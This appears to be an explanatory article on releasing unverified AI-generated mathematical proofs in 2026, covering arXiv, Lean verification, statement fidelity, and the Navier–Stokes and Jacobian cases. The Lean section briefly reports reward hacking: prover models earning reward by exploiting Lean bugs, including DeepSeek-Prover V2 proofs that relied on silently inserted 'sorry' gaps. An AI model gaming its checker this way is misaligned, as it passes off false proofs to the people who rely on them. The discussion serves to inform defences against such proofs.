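# Publishing AI-generated mathematical proofs before they are verified

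## Proofs, preprints and announcements in mathematics

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to solve many open mathematical problems, and the companies that run them released many of the proofs before anyone outside the companies had checked them. The largest release was on October 6, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published 722 papers on 372 open problems, as Information Age reported in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

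Mathematicians disagree about whether it is acceptable to release AI-generated proofs before they are verified. Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have posted their papers online ahead of peer review, in which other experts examine a paper before a journal publishes it. A company that releases an unchecked AI-generated proof could be following that custom, or breaking it if the custom depends on assurances that a human author gives and a company does not. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of what a proof is and how mathematicians come to accept one.

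### What a proof is and how it fails

A proof is a chain of reasoning that starts from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems and reaches a new statement, with every step following from what came before. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is a short example. It starts with any finite list of primes and defines N as their product plus 1. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides N. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so N must have one that is not on the list. Every finite list of primes is therefore incomplete, which means there are infinitely many primes.

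Students often write instead that N is itself prime, which is not always true. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. Changing one sentence fixes the proof, because the rest of the argument needs only a new prime factor.

Suppose someone applies the same argument to twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They multiply the primes on the list and look at the numbers just below and just above the product. No listed prime divides either number, so they conclude that both are prime and that there is always another pair of twins. But with the list 2, 3, 5, 7, the product is 210, and although 211 is prime, 209 is 11 × 19. The correction that repaired Euclid's proof does not work here, because new prime factors of the two numbers need not differ by 2, so the error leaves the whole result unproved.

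The size of an error in a proof is a poor guide to how serious it is. A mistake in one line can invalidate the whole proof, while an author may fill a gap of several pages in an afternoon. A failed proof does not make the theorem false, and the question is as open as it was before.

Checking is slow because written proofs leave out steps that the author expects a specialist to supply, and a careful reader has to fill them in. A formal proof leaves out no steps, because it is written in a computer language so that a program can check each one. Mathematicians also want more from a proof than confirmation that a result is true. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) write in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, that proofs confer the highest degree of certainty and also impart an understanding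 of why their conclusions are true. They add that specific authors take responsibility for a result's correctness, and that in principle nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument.

A proof can be certified as correct well before mathematicians understand it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and said they looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

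### From private draft to journal

A human-written proof usually begins as a private draft. The author shows it to a few colleagues, who look for gaps and for earlier work that it repeats. This stage can last for months, and the readers can still miss problems. For example, Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before it became public, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The draft was still unfinished when Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it on November 20, 2026, hours after Alpöge's release. Readers using AI models reported problems in it the same day, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

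The author then posts a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. Most mathematicians use arXiv, an online repository that opened in 1991 and held about two million papers some thirty years later. *ArXiv.org Reaches a Milestone and a Reckoning*, in Scientific American, reported that it was still unsettled whether arXiv was closer to a selective journal or to a warehouse.

arXiv posts mathematics papers without checking that their proofs are correct. Volunteer moderators, who are experts in their subjects, check whether a submission belongs in its subject area and would interest professional researchers. The repository's page *Volunteer Moderators* calls these "quick checks", and if a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes online. There is little time for more, since under the *Submission Guidelines* papers that arrive by 14:00 Eastern time generally appear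 at 20:00 on the repository's posting schedule. Moderators can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, contains plagiarism or needs heavy revision, but they do not referee the proof or give the author feedback on it. Being posted on arXiv is therefore some evidence that a paper looks like research mathematics, but almost no evidence that its theorem is true.

arXiv gives each preprint a date stamp and a permanent identifier. When authors replace the text, arXiv adds a numbered version, displays the newest one by default and keeps the older ones, so anyone can see what the authors claimed on a given date. The help page *Submission Version Availability* says this record helps peer review and helps establish who had a result first. It also instructs people who repeatedly attempt a famous proof to submit each attempt as a new version of a single preprint, even if nothing remains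 of the earlier text. *Withdrawing an article* explains that authors can withdraw a preprint they no longer stand by. This adds a version with a stated reason and no text, while the earlier text stays available.

Once the preprint is public, the author gives seminar talks on it, where specialists can stop the speaker at a step they doubt. Others work through the argument because they want to use the theorem. Meanwhile the author submits the paper to a journal, and an editor sends it to expert referees, who are usually anonymous to the author. They report on whether the paper is correct and important enough for the journal. This can take years for long technical papers, as Information Age observed. The author answers the referees' objections and revises the paper, and the journal publishes it if the editor is satisfied.

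Mathematicians sometimes accept a proof before it has been verified. In 2020 Johan Commelin was considering whether to translate a difficult proof by Peter Scholze, one of the best-known mathematicians of his generation, into a form that a computer could check. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he feared that after two years' work his colleagues would say Scholze had already proved it, even though Scholze himself was not entirely sure. Commelin's worry makes sense only if mathematicians treat an author's name as evidence. An AI-generated proof lacks that evidence unless a person with such a reputation vouches for it.

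### Posting, announcing and publishing

News coverage often fails to distinguish between posting a preprint, announcing a result and publishing in a journal, though these give readers quite different grounds for trusting the result.

Readers of a preprint can see the argument. They take on trust that the authors believe the proof, have checked it with reasonable care and will correct it if someone finds a mistake. They can test everything else, given enough time and expertise.

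An announcement is a public claim to have obtained a result, with or without the proof, whether on a press call, in a blog post or on social media. Without the proof, readers have only the speaker's word that one exists and is correct. Mathematicians have reason not to accept that alone, because claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

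On September 8, 2026, OpenAI told reporters on a call that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. It released no proof at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026) contrasted the call with preprints on related problems by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had posted formal proofs that anyone could run through a checking program. Within the day, OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) with a written proof and a formal one. The claim was true, but until the files appeared, nobody outside the company could have told it apart from a false one, and the public was already reading headlines such as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

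Some announcements include the evidence needed to check them. In July 2026 Alpöge wrote on the social network X that the Jacobian conjecture was false, and the post contained the counterexample itself, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* shows. The conjecture is that if a map built from polynomials has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives, that is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map must undo it. In Alpöge's example the determinant is constant, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so nothing can undo it. A reader can confirm this by substituting the numbers. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently checked the example by computer in an entry dated the day of the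 post.

Alper and colleagues object to announcing results through press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, because companies then gain publicity on a market timetable before mathematicians can evaluate the work. This objection applies well to the Navier–Stokes call but much less to the Jacobian post, where mathematicians could start evaluating the result at once. Providing the evidence with the claim matters more than the choice of channel.

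Readers of a journal article have reason to believe that an editor picked competent referees, that the referees examined the argument, and that the author dealt with any problems they found. Referees do miss errors, but their reading is still valuable because they did not write the paper and have no stake in its being right.

Several of the AI releases of 2026 don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, a question of Paul Erdős's about points in the plane, listed only the company as author, though a May post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had verified the proof. Scientific American reported in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that OpenAI had also asked outside experts for a companion paper. The Riemann hypothesis release consisted of a four-page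 note and code, with no paper. A September post on Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians had begun to use Lean, the programming language used for most such formal proofs, as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing up an explanation of it. Such a release can offer better evidence that a theorem is true than an ordinary preprint does, but it gives people much less to read.

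### How a language model produces a proof

A language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time, using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing that includes mathematical papers. Developers then train it further on problems whose solutions a computer can check, reinforcing the patterns that led to correct ones. Alper and colleagues point out that formal proofs give developers an almost unlimited supply of feedback, because a program can check them without human oversight. When given an open problem, the model generates long working notes in which it tries and abandons different approaches. Developers may run many copies at once. The Next Web put the number in the Navier–Stokes effort at roughly 10,000, and Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quoted OpenAI's statement that they reached a solution after about 88 hours, with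 another 17 for the formal proof. The October results took far less computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average equivalent to about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. The model finally writes up the argument in the ordinary style of a research paper. That style is weak evidence that the argument is correct, because a model that has learned how good proofs are worded and laid out can present a false step as easily as a true one. Fluent technical prose from a human author at least suggests years of study, but readers who assume the same of AI-generated text will give it too much credit.

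Unintelligible writing is a sound reason to reject a manuscript, but it doesn't settle whether the theorem is true either. One mathematician told Information Age that a paper in the October release was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

### Events from October 2025 to November 2026

- **October 2025:** OpenAI staff wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had in fact found solutions already in the literature.
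- **February 2026:** A group of mathematicians set AI systems ten research questions under the name First Proof and held back their own answers; AI developers posted attempted proofs.
- **May 20, 2026:** OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
- **July 20, 2026:** Alpöge posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable.
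- **August 6, 2026:** Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported charges about attribution after the company released ten AI-generated results.
- **September 8, 2026:** OpenAI announced and then released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.
- **October 6, 2026:** OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts.
- **October 26, 2026:** OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve; the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).
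- **November 20, 2026:** Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

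## What it can mean that a proof has been checked

When a company says it has checked a proof, it may mean that a model reread its own work, that a computer verified every step, or something in between. These checks catch different errors, so readers learn little from the word "checked" unless the company specifies who or what did the checking.

### Degrees of checking

The weakest check is a model's review of its own proof. The developers ask the model to reread the text and look for steps that do not follow, often in a fresh session without the original working notes. This can find a dropped sign, a forgotten case or a lemma that is used but never proved. It is less likely to find an error that comes from the model's training, because the same training shapes the review. In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, the mathematician Emily Riehl describes a student who asked Google's model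 Gemini whether the orthogonal matrices form a subspace of the square matrices. Gemini defined both terms correctly, answered yes and gave three reasons, all of them false. One was that the zero matrix is orthogonal, but an orthogonal matrix times its transpose gives the identity matrix, and the zero matrix times its transpose gives zero. Models have become much stronger since then, but they can still define a term correctly and then make a false deduction about it.

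A second model may lack some of the first one's blind spots, though models from different companies learn from much the same mathematical literature. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a case where review by AI failed. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean code. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful. Lean users soon rejected the claim. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a reader who went through them found none that were accurate. Yet when Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to compare one lemma in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version, the model found a real discrepancy in under four minutes, which they worked through by hand. Models seem to do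 better with a narrow question whose answer a person then checks than with a general request for approval.

The company's mathematicians can catch errors that take wider knowledge to spot. They may notice that the proof misquotes a known theorem, that it proves something easier than the stated problem, or that someone solved the problem years ago. But they work to their employer's timetable and cannot read everything. Shortly after the Navier–Stokes release, Alexander Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that no human was publicly known to have read all 166 of its pages.

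Outside experts have no stake in the result, and a company can choose people who know the exact subject, but they still tend to read selectively. Riehl quotes Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist who found mistakes in his own published and well-studied papers. Voevodsky observed that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments they know to be correct. She also quotes Peter Scholze, who believed that the study groups working through his theory of condensed mathematics around the world had all stopped short of the one proof he had doubts about. AI-generated proofs usually look like correct arguments too, so experts who read them selectively may miss a false step.

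Acceptance by journal referees is stronger evidence, but it still means only that they judged the proof to be probably correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After four years of work, twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The Annals of Mathematics published it in 2005. Hales was not satisfied and started a project to write out the whole argument as a formal proof, which took eleven years, as Riehl recounts.

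A formal proof removes the uncertainty that Hales's referees were left with. A program checks every step with the same rigor, so no step can pass just because it looks familiar. The errors it can miss are outside the proof, in the theorem's statement and the accompanying text.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user writes definitions, then the statement of a theorem, then a proof. Most people write the proof with tactics, small programs that find or fill in steps. Each tactic has to produce a proof term, which spells out the complete deduction in Lean's core language. The kernel, a small program that only checks proof terms, then confirms that every step applies a rule of the logic correctly. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel rejects any incorrect proof term the tactic produces.

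The same reasoning applies to AI-generated proofs. The kernel checks only the resulting term, regardless of how the model arrived at its argument, so mathematicians can rely on a formal proof from a source they have no other reason to trust.

The kernel establishes that a theorem follows from the axioms and definitions in the files. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean records the gap as an axiom. The editor can show blue ticks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete even if a lemma it depends on contains such a gap. Lean's guide to validating proofs therefore recommends a command that prints every axiom a theorem uses. The list should contain only the three standard axioms. If it contains any other, the proof holds only if that axiom does.

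Lean's guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system to look valid. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Developers train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and a model can earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the software. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion opened by Jason Rute (2025), one participant recalled that some proofs published with the model DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false. They had exploited a bug in an older version of Lean that sometimes filled a gap with "sorry" without warning. Printing the axioms that the proofs relied on would have revealed the problem.

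The kernel has had bugs too. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed one that could have let a malicious program get any statement accepted. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a different flaw, outside the kernel and since patched by Lean's developers, that made a nonsensical proof appear as checked. Exploiting either flaw required code written for that purpose, so there is good reason to run the stricter checks on AI-generated code but little reason to doubt a theorem that has passed them.

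### When the formal statement is wrong

A formal proof is only useful if the formal statement means the same as the written theorem. This property, called statement fidelity, can fail even in school arithmetic. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number. Lean therefore returns 0 when the ordinary answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. This affects the statement that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n. When n = 0, the subtraction gives 0 and the addition gives 1, so the equation becomes 1 = 0. The formal statement is false, although it is trivially true in ordinary algebra.

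If an author tries to prove this statement, the kernel will reject every attempt and the author will look for the reason. But suppose an author instead assumes it, listing "n − 1 + 1 = n for every n" among the hypotheses of a theorem as a seemingly harmless reminder. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Lean would accept a very short proof of the theorem whatever its conclusion, even the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel would have made no mistake, but the theorem would be worthless. The author could repair it by requiring n to be at least 1, or by using the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1.

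Bastounis and colleagues construct a case that is harder to spot. In it, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so r does not exist either. But Lean's operation for finding the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A natural translation therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark as a theorem.

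They also prove that no program can decide, for every definition of this type, whether the number it describes exists, so no automatic translator can be faithful for all possible texts. A person can still check one particular statement, and this is often manageable because a statement and its definitions can be short even when the proof is very long.

Lean's developers built a tool called Comparator, originally for competitions, that separates writing a theorem's statement from writing its proof. Someone who wants a proof writes a challenge file with the definitions and the theorem, and puts "sorry" where the proof should go. The prover supplies a solution file that contains the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where hostile code can do no damage. It confirms that everything the statement depends on is identical in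 the two files and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then runs the whole proof through the kernel again, and through a second kernel if the user asks for one. A solution that adds a hypothesis to the theorem or changes a definition fails the comparison.

Lean's *Comparator* page also gives an example of what the tool cannot catch. Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. A solver asked for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis could supply the hypothesis itself, prove that it is equivalent to itself, and pass. The page therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, for any challenge that leaves definitions open.

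Comparator also takes the challenge file as given, and Rute warned that the file itself could misstate the problem. A company that writes its own challenge file protects readers against a proof that alters the statement, but readers still rely on the company to have stated the problem correctly. A statement written by someone else is better evidence. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* provides one for Navier–Stokes. It gives Lean versions of all four alternatives in the official prize problem and explains its choices, such as how to define a rate of change at the starting instant.

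Few theorems have an independent formal statement like this. The mathematician Timothy Chow remarked in Rute's discussion that checking a formal proof of a famous conjecture is much easier than checking one of an arbitrary lemma in a preprint. He thought an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean theorem matched the written lemma, even with a cooperative author.

### The Jacobian counterexample

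The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture needed almost none of this machinery. The map takes three numbers x, y and z to three others:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4) every term containing x or y vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, so both points map to the same point.

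It remains to show that the Jacobian determinant is constant. This calculation is longer, but it is routine algebra that a computer can do in moments, and the answer is −2. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao called the verification extremely quick. He called the result surprising because the determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, but every term except the constant cancels. He gave the number of cancelling terms as 1,299, but the formula printed beside that figure gives 1,329. The error doesn't affect the rest of the post.

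The degree of checking hardly matters here, because a student with pencil and paper gets the same answer as a referee or a proof assistant. It also makes no difference that an AI model found the example. Beyond the arithmetic, Ramos and colleagues formally proved that the entries in the determinant are the derivatives of the map, and they extended the example to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. They made no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

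The calculation does not explain why such a map exists. By the day after the announcement, mathematicians had found most of an explanation, which Tao set out. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same product. A small change in the cubic does not mix up its roots, so the multiplication can be undone near any one of those inputs but not globally, which is the behavior the conjecture had ruled out. Turning this into a map on ordinary three-dimensional space takes a further step, and Tao wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that step.

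### The Navier–Stokes theorem and its written proof

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has a formal proof and a long written proof, which need separate assessments. The Lean code, in OpenAI's repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*, covers two theorems. According to the repository, the first is that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth applied force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The second is a similar statement for a fluid in a periodic space. These are alternatives C and D in the official description of the prize problem. The repository includes instructions for checking the proofs with Comparator, and Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result.

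Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They asked whether it also verifies the 166-page written argument, and found two places where that argument differs from the Lean proof.

One example is Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation by dividing each frequency component of a function F by a number that may be very small. The division can magnify a component roughly in proportion to its frequency, so F has to be smooth enough for the sum over all frequencies to stay finite. In the written proof, controlling m derivatives of the solution takes m + 4 derivatives of F. The terms of the sum then shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is just enough to keep the sum finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like the inverse fourth power, so it needs m + 5 derivatives. Its estimate is weaker than the paper's, so the code does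 not verify the lemma as printed. But the functions in question have derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem with the weaker estimate.

The other mismatch, at equation 10.19, is more fundamental because the Lean proof uses a different argument from the written one. The equation is part of an argument that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The written proof uses a theorem from the literature to bound a term involving pressure by the local size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean proof splits the same integral differently and needs only a more elementary fact, but its bound also depends on how steeply the difference varies. The paper's inequality relating these two quantities cannot convert one bound into the other.

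Mismatches like these are a normal result of how AI systems formalize proofs. The system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, but nothing in this procedure tests whether the reasoning stayed the same. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, and asked for this argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted "the proof" might have believed that the original argument was sound.

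They did not find a fault in OpenAI's proof, though their title and abstract could suggest that they did, and they explicitly make no claim about whether the written argument is correct. They compared two passages closely and thought more mismatches were likely. Both of the written estimates may well be right, but the paper establishes that the formal proof cannot be used to confirm them, so experts need to read the written text as they would any other long preprint.

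How much this matters depends on what a mathematician wants from the result. Someone who needs to know whether the equations can break down already has the answer. Someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper has to check it first, because only the version with five extra derivatives has formal support. It matters most to people who hope to learn the method, since they have to rely on the written text. Gamburd contrasts that text with the related work of Alpöge and Buckmaster, whose main ideas Buckmaster explained to Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

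### Riehl's proposal

Riehl has proposed a norm that mathematicians not count an AI-generated text as a proof until it meets two conditions. First, the text must be paired with a formalization of all its definitions, theorems and proofs. Second, the proof assistant must accept the formalization, and expert human referees must vet both the formalization and the text. She proposed this because of what she calls "vibe proving", the production of arguments that look right but contain a subtle error. As a journal editor in a field of long, technical papers, she was extremely concerned about having to tell such arguments from sound ones.

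Kevin Buzzard (2025), in *Discussion*, posted Riehl's slide to a forum for Lean users that November, and it quickly drew objections. Chow's first worry was that it set a double standard, since an argument's origin should not matter if people have vetted it properly. Riehl answered that the higher standard was deliberate. She argued that a human-written proof has more evidence behind it than appears on the page, so its author can often supply a missing step, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. In a parallel debate that Peva Blanchard (2025) opened in *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math*, Matteo Capucci added that human mathematicians have training that others trust and stake their reputations on what they publish. These replies justify a different standard for proofs that no person understands. They are less convincing when a mathematician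 gets an idea from a model, works through every detail and is ready to take responsibility for it. Rute raised that case, and Riehl allowed that a written proof might be enough if the argument was short and easy in retrospect.

The other main objection was practical. Rute pointed out that formal proofs were hard to produce in many areas of mathematics because Lean's library lacked the background theory, which somebody would have to formalize first. Chow predicted that most people would deny using a model if doing so spared them months of work with a proof assistant. Rute had already met a recent PhD who got a key idea for a thesis problem from a language model and did not want to admit it for fear of being looked down upon. Tao suggested a compromise in which authors formalize only the most intricate part of a paper and take earlier results from the literature as axioms. Riehl agreed that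 this made sense in many situations. Lean can also print the list of axioms, so a reader can see exactly which results the proof assumes.

Within a year, formalizing a proof took far less work, at least for the companies. John Cook (2026) wrote in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing formal proofs had been "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. OpenAI formalized its Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day, and Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. A laboratory with systems like these can hardly cite effort or missing libraries as a reason not to formalize a proof. A mathematician working alone may still have those reasons, and waiting for a formal proof can delay publication. The blog Computational Complexity reported that Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

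Riehl's requirement that human referees vet the result has become the harder one to meet. Gamburd put the Navier–Stokes code at 616,000 lines. Referees could read only the formal statement and the written text, but under her norm they must also vet the formalization, including its proofs, which is where they would find mismatches like those in Lemma 8.6 and equation 10.19 and where most of the reading is. Riehl and her co-authors had sent a journal an 87-page preprint with a library of formal proofs, and when she gave the talk they were still waiting for a referee's report. On a strict reading of her norm, the Navier–Stokes text would not have counted as a proof when OpenAI released it, even though its theorem was beyond reasonable doubt. The Jacobian counterexample would also have failed until referees looked at it, which seems excessive for something a student can verify in an afternoon.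 The norm works best for long written arguments and would need an exception for results that anyone can check by calculation.

Other critics doubted that correctness was the main problem. In Blanchard's discussion, Kevin Carlson expected formal checking to become the "easy part" and thought it was much harder to show that a result was important. John Baez predicted that if universities and journals prized formal proofs, people would produce many rigorous proofs of boring results. Their point limits what Riehl's norm can achieve, but it is not an argument against using the norm to guard against false theorems.

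### The Annals statement on computer-assisted proofs

Journals faced a version of this problem before language models existed. The Annals of Mathematics states on its *Editorial Board* page that it will consider computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. Referees check the human part of such a proof, which reduces the problem to something a computer can handle, in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against error, for example by using interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding, by writing code that an interested reader can follow, or by repeating calculations. The journal prints the human part and keeps the code and output on its website.

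The statement is a precedent for publishing a theorem that rests on material no referee has read in full. But it assumes that a person wrote the reduction and that the computer only calculated. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, an AI system produced both the written argument and the code. A journal could still apply the same method by having referees read the 166 pages as they would any paper, and by examining the Lean files for their axioms, their definitions and the origin of the challenge file. It would have to do both because the two proofs diverge, so approval of the code would not extend to the text. A person would also have to submit the paper, since the journal's current *Submission Guidelines* accept only human authors, who must take full responsibility for its correctness.

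## How mathematicians have treated unchecked proofs by people

In the early 1990s mathematicians argued in print about how to treat results that nobody had fully proved. Physicists working on string theory and quantum field theory were producing formulas about knots and higher-dimensional spaces. Many of the formulas looked right, but many of the physicists were neither trained nor interested in rigorous proof. Jaffe and Quinn proposed rules for such work in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), and the dispute that followed covered most of what mathematicians expect from someone who releases a result before it is checked.

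### Jaffe and Quinn's rules

Jaffe and Quinn divided mathematical work into a speculative stage, in which people guess at results and sketch reasons for them, and a rigorous stage, in which they correct the guesses and prove them. They welcomed speculation, but not when authors presented it as proof. They thought the worst damage came from the way mathematicians traditionally give credit only once for each result. If a famous mathematician claims a theorem with only an outline of a proof, anyone who spends years supplying the missing steps gets little recognition. Others therefore avoid the subject, which becomes what Jaffe and Quinn called a "dead area", where the gaps stay open and nobody knows which results are safe to use.

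One of their examples came from Jaffe's research. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos, both respected mathematicians, announced a theorem about phase transitions in quantum field theory. Jaffe was working on the same problem with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. Two years later no proof had appeared, so the three resumed their work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement a couple of years after that.

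Jaffe and Quinn thought that straightforward mistakes did less harm. Max Dehn published a proof of a basic lemma about three-dimensional spaces in 1910, and a reader found an error. Mathematicians then knew that the lemma was still unproved, and Christos Papakyriakopoulos got full credit for proving it in 1957.

Jaffe and Quinn called their remedy "truth in advertising". Authors would either give complete proofs or state that the work was incomplete and leave a major share of the credit for whoever proved the result. An incomplete paper would say "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally, its title would also carry a warning, so that the warning appeared in every citation. Journals would print announcements of results only as summaries of full papers they had already accepted. Jaffe and Quinn did not object to people circulating announcements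 informally, but they wanted a firm distinction between refereed publication and a posting on an electronic bulletin board.

### The replies

The following year the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society printed replies from fifteen mathematicians and physicists. Several agreed that authors should say plainly what they had proved, and most of the disagreement was over whether mathematicians needed rules about it. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), found the tone too authoritarian and argued that new subjects usually begin with dubious reasoning. Armand Borel trusted mathematics to correct itself without guidelines from pundits.

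The rule about credit drew objections. Atiyah pointed out that W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty and that better analysts had repaired it, yet mathematicians still honored Hodge because his idea mattered more than the repair. No fixed share of credit can be fair in every case because, as Albert Schwarz observed, completing a proof is sometimes a hundred times harder than finding the heuristic argument and sometimes needs only a careful student.

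Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, raised the more serious difficulty that labels help only if authors know their work is incomplete. As far as he knew, everyone in Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales had tried their best to state correct results. Expert readers may miss an author's mistakes too. Karl Weierstrass and Charles Hermite, who judged Henri Poincaré's prize essay on celestial mechanics, both missed a major error that Poincaré found himself. Gray added that unreliable claims do the most harm to people far from the main research centers, who do not hear which results the experts privately discount.

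Two of the respondents were especially critical of publicity. Morris Hirsch described respected mathematicians who had announced solutions to famous conjectures, lectured widely on them, never supplied details and finally admitted they were wrong. He called this "inexcusable". Saunders Mac Lane recalled a false claim about the Poincaré conjecture that had reached the New York Times, and wrote that "false and advertised claims have negative value". Hirsch's complaint was about claims that nobody could examine, so it doesn't cover a written proof that nobody has examined yet.

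Schwarz also proposed more detailed labels. An author could state that the paper contained a complete proof, that a full proof existed and was available on request, that the gaps could probably be filled without new ideas, or that the argument could not be made rigorous by the methods used. These labels resemble a verification status for an AI-generated proof, but they record only the author's own work and opinion, not whether anyone else has checked the proof.

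### Thurston on understanding and trust

Jaffe and Quinn used William Thurston as a cautionary example. In the 1970s he proved that a large class of three-dimensional spaces, the Haken manifolds, can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had never fully published the proof and that for many researchers the claim had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston gave his own account in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote this essay as a general philosophy of mathematics and forget that he was defending his own work.

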